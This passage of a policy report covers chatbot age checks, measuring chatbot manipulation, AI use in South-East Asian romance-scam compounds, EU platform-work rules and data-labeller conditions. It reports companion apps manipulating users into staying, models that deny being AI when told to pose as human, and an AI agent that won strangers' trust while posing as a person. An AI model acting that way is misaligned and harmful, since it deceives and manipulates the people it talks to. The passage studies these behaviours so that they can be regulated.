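Under SB 243, an operator that doesn't know a user's age can avoid the duties for minors. Adam's Law removes this advantage by requiring operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

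When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for their age. It then sends apps the user's age group, which is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This reveals little about the person, but the age group is wrong if the age entered was false, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet is identified as an adult.

Many people open chatbots in a web browser, where the signal may be missing. When it is, California's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, government identification, or a cryptographic proof that shows only whether someone is a minor. Ticking a box would not be enough. Colorado's draft rules accept largely the same methods.

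Facial age estimation makes many mistakes near the age limit. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the average error on visa photographs was about 3.1 years. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. An app with a cut-off of 18 would then treat 22% of 15-year-olds as adults and 30% of 20-year-olds as minors.

The app could ask for further proof from anyone who looks under 25. Only about 0.5% of 15-year-olds would then pass on their face alone, but 78% of 22-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. The actual figures depend on the software, the camera and the user, but raising the age limit to stop more children always means checking more adults.

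Identity documents are more accurate but riskier to collect. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. A leak from a companion app could be worse if it linked a passport to intimate conversations. A cryptographic proof avoids this because the app receives only a yes or no. A separate organisation still has to check the document, and people without documents need another option.

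An operator can avoid age checks by applying the protections for children to everyone, but adults would then have a two-hour daily limit until they proved their age. Most companies will probably prefer to check ages. A better compromise would be to limit time only for children but apply the ban on discouraging breaks to all users, since adults lose nothing by being free to leave an app.

Protection also reduces users' privacy after the age check. To find users at risk of suicide, operators may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive mental health information, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. Adam's Law requires them to keep some of these records for at least three years.

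### Can a law separate manipulation from persuasion?

Critics of these laws can object that all conversation influences people. A teacher who ends a lesson with "tomorrow you'll find out why" appeals to the same curiosity as the most effective companion reply. A chatbot may also have a good reason to keep someone talking, for instance until a suicidal user reaches a crisis line. Adam's Law has no explicit exception for this, though a duty to take "reasonable measures" could allow it.

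The objection is strong against a general ban on manipulation, but much weaker when a user has said goodbye, because the company then knows the user wants to leave. Even without a theory of persuasion, regulators could require the app to accept a goodbye unless someone is in danger.

For less clear cases, researchers have proposed measuring both the method and its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative cues and, separately, how far the model changed participants' beliefs and decisions, some of which had real stakes. Both measures are necessary because the most blatant method may not have the largest effect. In the study of companion apps, the app that hinted at a secret kept people longest, although the one that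 described grabbing the user's arm was the most blatant.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) proposes measuring how much manipulative answers alter users' judgement, trust and compliance. It also covers whether the effects last and spread to other people, which a single session cannot show. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sort manipulative answers by whether they affect users' beliefs, the time they spend or the choices they make. An inspector could use these categories as a checklist. Users' opinions are a poor test if they don't notice the influence.

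Inspectors could easily miss a model that manipulates only 2% of its users. To catch it, they would have to send the same request from pairs of invented users who differ in one trait, such as age or dependence on the chatbot, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to compare how one model treated two kinds of user. They warn that harmful behaviour may appear only in conversations like those used in training, which outsiders rarely see. Inspectors therefore need access to the company's training conversations and to the scores it used to reward the model.

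Adam's Law gives independent auditors access to the documents they need, but the first audits are not due until 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

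## Fraud, forced labour and work managed by AI

Companion apps can profit from users' loneliness through subscription fees, and scam compounds exploit loneliness to take people's savings. Many of the people writing the scam messages are also victims. Criminal syndicates lure them with fake job offers, hold them in guarded buildings and force them to defraud strangers online.

### The scam compounds

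At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across South-East Asia, though not all are captives, according to a UN human rights office report summarised by UN News (2026). About three-quarters of the scam compounds are in the Mekong region. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) found that by late 2025 the people trafficked into scam centres came from nearly 80 countries, up from 66 early that year. New centres had also appeared in the Middle East, West Africa and Central America.

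The UN report cites estimates that the industry takes in about $64 billion a year worldwide. Even if those 300,000 workers brought in all of it, each would average less than $600 a day. The Online Citizen's *UN report details grave abuses against people trafficked into scam centres* (2026) quotes a Thai victim's account of targets of about $9,500 a day, in which workers who missed them were fined, beaten or sold to a harsher compound. If that target applied to one person, it was about sixteen times the average, so managers would nearly always have had an excuse to punish someone.

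Criminal marketplaces sell both chatbots for grooming victims and voice clones made from ten seconds of audio. INTERPOL also reports that when an investment fraud fails, captives may have to blackmail the target with AI-altered sexual images. It cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud. AI may not have caused all of that difference, because the richest and best organised groups are probably the most likely to buy AI tools.

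### Romance scams run by people and by AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how syndicates use AI in "romance-baiting". In this fraud, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance with the rest. Senior staff then persuade the victims to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform, which may pay out small sums at first but later blocks withdrawals.

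The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which are mostly scripted text chat. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but other divisions may be organised differently.

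All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply, or had ChatGPT improve the tone of their own messages or translate them into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper.

To test whether AI could build trust by itself, the researchers had 22 volunteers text two partners over WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing mistakes, paused before answering and went offline at night.

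On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and trusted it more than the human, a difference in trust that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The result on trust is stronger than the result on the apps, which depends on a gap of six people and compares partners who recommended different apps. The human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice and were not under threat of beatings, so an experienced scammer might do better than the AI. But a syndicate only needs AI that can win enough of a stranger's trust for a senior scammer to take over, and the experiment suggests that AI could already do this in 2025.

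### Would automation free the captives?

As long as workers still copy and paste from a chatbot, AI makes each captive more productive. If it let one worker handle three times as many conversations, the division in Myanmar could replace its 261 chat workers with 87, or keep all 261 and pursue three times as many victims. A syndicate has little reason to cut its workforce until it runs out of people to defraud. AI translation also makes it worthwhile to traffic people who share no language with the targets.

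Fully automating the first two stages would remove the main reason for holding most of these workers. Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to move in this direction as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds, because software is easier to hide than a building full of workers.

Forced labour may already be losing its cost advantage. If 261 workers each have 30 conversations a day and write 50 messages in each, they write about 390,000 messages. At 500 tokens per message, an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, running at a tenth of its full speed, could write them in about nine hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $18. Long chat histories might multiply the computation by ten, but even $180 a day is less than it costs to guard and feed 261 people, although a model this small might be less convincing than Claude. With the longer histories, the work would still need only about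 four H100s, too few for controls on large amounts of compute to apply.

Fully automating scams would probably reduce forced labour eventually, but it would also increase the number of people defrauded, at least until the senior staff who take the money could handle no more victims. Instead of freeing their captives, syndicates could sell them, demand ransoms or use their faces for video calls. Governments therefore can't rely on automation to free people from the compounds.

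### Where a fraud can be stopped

Suppose a worker in Myanmar befriends a retired teacher in Leeds and, after two months, a manager persuades her to invest £60,000.

#### The model account

The AI provider could ban the worker's account, but first it has to recognise the fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues, and none correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, always for the wrong reason, such as labelling a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats, but the romance scams read like kind conversation.

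These tools checked one message at a time, and the test did not cover providers' monitoring of whole accounts. A provider might notice that one account is writing to forty men as the same wealthy businesswoman. It would still miss the theft if a manager handled that stage without AI.

The teacher couldn't rely on asking whether she was talking to an AI. When the researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, every model denied being an AI each time it was asked.

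#### Phone networks and messaging services

Phone companies can stop fraudsters from sending texts under a bank's name. Singapore introduced a register of permitted sender names in 2022, and its authorities reported 64% fewer scams by text message in the second quarter of that year than in the last quarter of 2021. The earlier quarter included an unusually large wave of fake bank messages, so the register probably accounts for only part of the drop. It also doesn't prevent scams that begin with a stranger pretending to have texted the wrong number.

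Messaging services can see that a new account has contacted hundreds of strangers, even if they can't read encrypted chats. WhatsApp said it removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many people avoided losses, because scam centres can replace the removed accounts with new ones.

Internet providers can cut off a whole scam compound. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The operators of a compound can look for another connection, but they may have few choices in a remote border area.

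#### Social platforms

Many victims first meet the scammer on a dating app or social network. Insiders said the identity documents used to set up scam profiles often cost $70 to $100. Stricter identity checks would raise this price, but one successful fraud would still pay for hundreds of profiles.

Platforms can also have a financial reason to tolerate fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad, and said it fights fraud aggressively.

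Lawmakers have begun to change this incentive. A 2025 Australian law allows the government to impose anti-scam duties on platforms, banks and phone companies, with fines that can reach A$50 million or more. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that if a platform knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the platform should compensate a bank that has refunded a victim.

#### Banks and crypto exchanges

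Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so the receiving bank also has a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in claims covered by the rule.

A refund moves the loss to the banks but doesn't by itself prevent the fraud. According to the industry body UK Finance, losses from this type of fraud were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, though the number of cases fell by 8%.

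The teacher might get nothing back, because the British rule covers only transfers between UK accounts, and only when someone else controls the receiving account. In a typical romance-baiting scam, she would move her savings to a crypto exchange account in her own name, then send cryptocurrency from there to the fake platform. Lawmakers could extend the duty to exchanges, or require exchanges to delay a new customer's first large withdrawal and check its destination against known scam addresses.

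Her bank could warn her, but after two months she may trust her new friend more than the bank. Since July 2025, Singaporean law has allowed police to order banks to block transfers by someone the police believe is being defrauded, even if that person objects. This seriously intrudes on an adult's control of their own money, so each order lasts at most 30 days unless the police extend it.

#### Police

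UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, lists an INTERPOL operation in Africa that led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million. The scam industry takes in $64 billion a year, or about $4.3 million every 35 minutes. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged the head of Cambodia's Prince Group and sought forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin.

Police also need to identify who was forced to take part. Operation Liberterra III, which INTERPOL ran with 119 countries against trafficking and migrant smuggling of all kinds, led to over 3,700 arrests and identified 4,414 victims. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants governments to guarantee that they won't punish trafficking victims for crimes they were forced to commit. This would also help investigators, since survivors who expect to go to prison have little reason to testify.

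### When software is the boss

Delivery and taxi apps are not comparable to scam compounds, since their workers can leave. But someone who needs the income may still have to accept unfair terms, and software now sets many of those terms:

- **Pay:** The app calculates an offer from distance, demand and other data. The worker usually has a few seconds to accept it and can't see what others would get.
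- **Tasks:** The app decides who receives each job, and may take ratings or past refusals into account.
- **Dismissal:** If ratings fall too low or a program suspects fraud, the app can block the worker's account.

Oxford researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had shared their data. After Uber introduced variable pay in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber disputed the findings and said its drivers are guaranteed at least the minimum wage while on trips. Drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical, but only Uber has data on all its drivers.

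*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Roughly one in seven respondents had therefore lost access despite doing nothing wrong. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings.

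European data-protection law already restricts automated dismissal. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because, between 2018 and 2022, the company's software blocked drivers over suspected fraud or poor reviews without a human decision (European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

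### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further. Its rules on software protect self-employed workers as well as employees, with a few exceptions. Platforms must:

- not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotions or private conversations, predict whether they will join a union or strike, infer their health or ethnicity, or collect data while they are not working
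- tell workers which factors the software considers, how much weight each one has, and how their behaviour affects decisions
- have a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account
- give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks
- correct a decision that violated the worker's rights, or pay compensation if that is impossible
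- evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved

If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive also presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim a minimum wage and paid leave, which matters a great deal to those who earn least. In a French survey cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the minimum wage.

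Platforms argue that workers would lose their flexibility if they became employees, and that companies might leave. The evidence from Spain is mixed. Deliveroo left in 2021 as a law making riders employees took effect, though it also had a weak market position there. Glovo resisted for years, then announced in December 2024 that it would employ its Spanish riders.

The directive doesn't stop software from setting pay, and learning how the app calculated a low fare doesn't raise a self-employed driver's pay. The rule on human decisions could also become a formality. A manager who confirms 200 deactivations in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each one on average. The directive requires reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule the software, so inspectors should check how often they do so.

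Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

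The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, so a worker can't enforce it directly against a private company. Germany had not published a draft law by 1 December, so drivers there still have to rely on older rules such as the one used against Uber. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late with a law protecting whistleblowers.

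Platforms may also avoid responsibility by using subcontractors. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted workers but lets governments choose how to provide it. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their workers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting.

### The people who label data

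The directive covers only work performed in the EU, so it does not protect workers in Nairobi who label text for American developers. Some of these workers also sort disturbing material to train filters that detect it.

In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and other costs. OpenAI said that the work was necessary to filter out harmful content, and that it had understood Sama to be responsible for pay and mental health support.

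Low pay is also common on platforms where people do small tasks. A 2018 study of 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk found that they earned a median of about $2 an hour, partly because they spent unpaid time searching for tasks and doing work that clients rejected.

The best-documented psychological harm comes from content moderation, which involves similar material. More than 180 moderators in Kenya who had reviewed Facebook posts sued Meta and its contractors, and a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Because they were all involved in a lawsuit, the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 an appeals court allowed the cases to proceed. Meta says it requires contractors to provide counselling and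 above-average pay, and lets moderators blur images.

In January 2025, contractors for the data-labelling company Scale AI also sued in the United States, alleging that disturbing prompts had caused them psychological harm. The company replied that it warns people about sensitive content, allows them to opt out and offers wellness programmes. Opting out gives workers little protection if they then have no other paid task.

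#### What buyers and lawmakers can require

Developers can set better conditions in their contracts with suppliers. A useful contract would specify workers' take-home pay, including pay for waiting time, as well as the price paid to the supplier. It would also limit the hours spent on disturbing material, fund counselling that continues after the job ends, and allow auditors to interview workers without their managers present. If a project takes a million hours of work, raising take-home pay by $3 an hour costs $3 million plus taxes, a small sum for a company training a leading model.

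The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, has published guidelines on the treatment of data-labelling workers, and Google DeepMind has worked with it to apply them. The guidelines are voluntary, and outsiders can rarely check whether a company follows them. A government buying AI systems could require suppliers to disclose their labelling contractors and submit to audits.

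Supply-chain laws make some of these checks compulsory. The EU's due-diligence directive will require very large companies to look for and address human-rights abuses among their suppliers. Lawmakers have narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They also delayed it until 2029 and dropped an EU-wide right for victims to sue. The directive should cover Google and Meta, but many smaller developers will fall outside it.

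Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify the International Labour Organization's new treaty on platform work. The treaty could help data workers who get their tasks through platforms, if their countries ratify and enforce it. A country that acts alone risks losing the work to a cheaper one. Duties on the developer reduce this risk because they apply wherever workers label the data.
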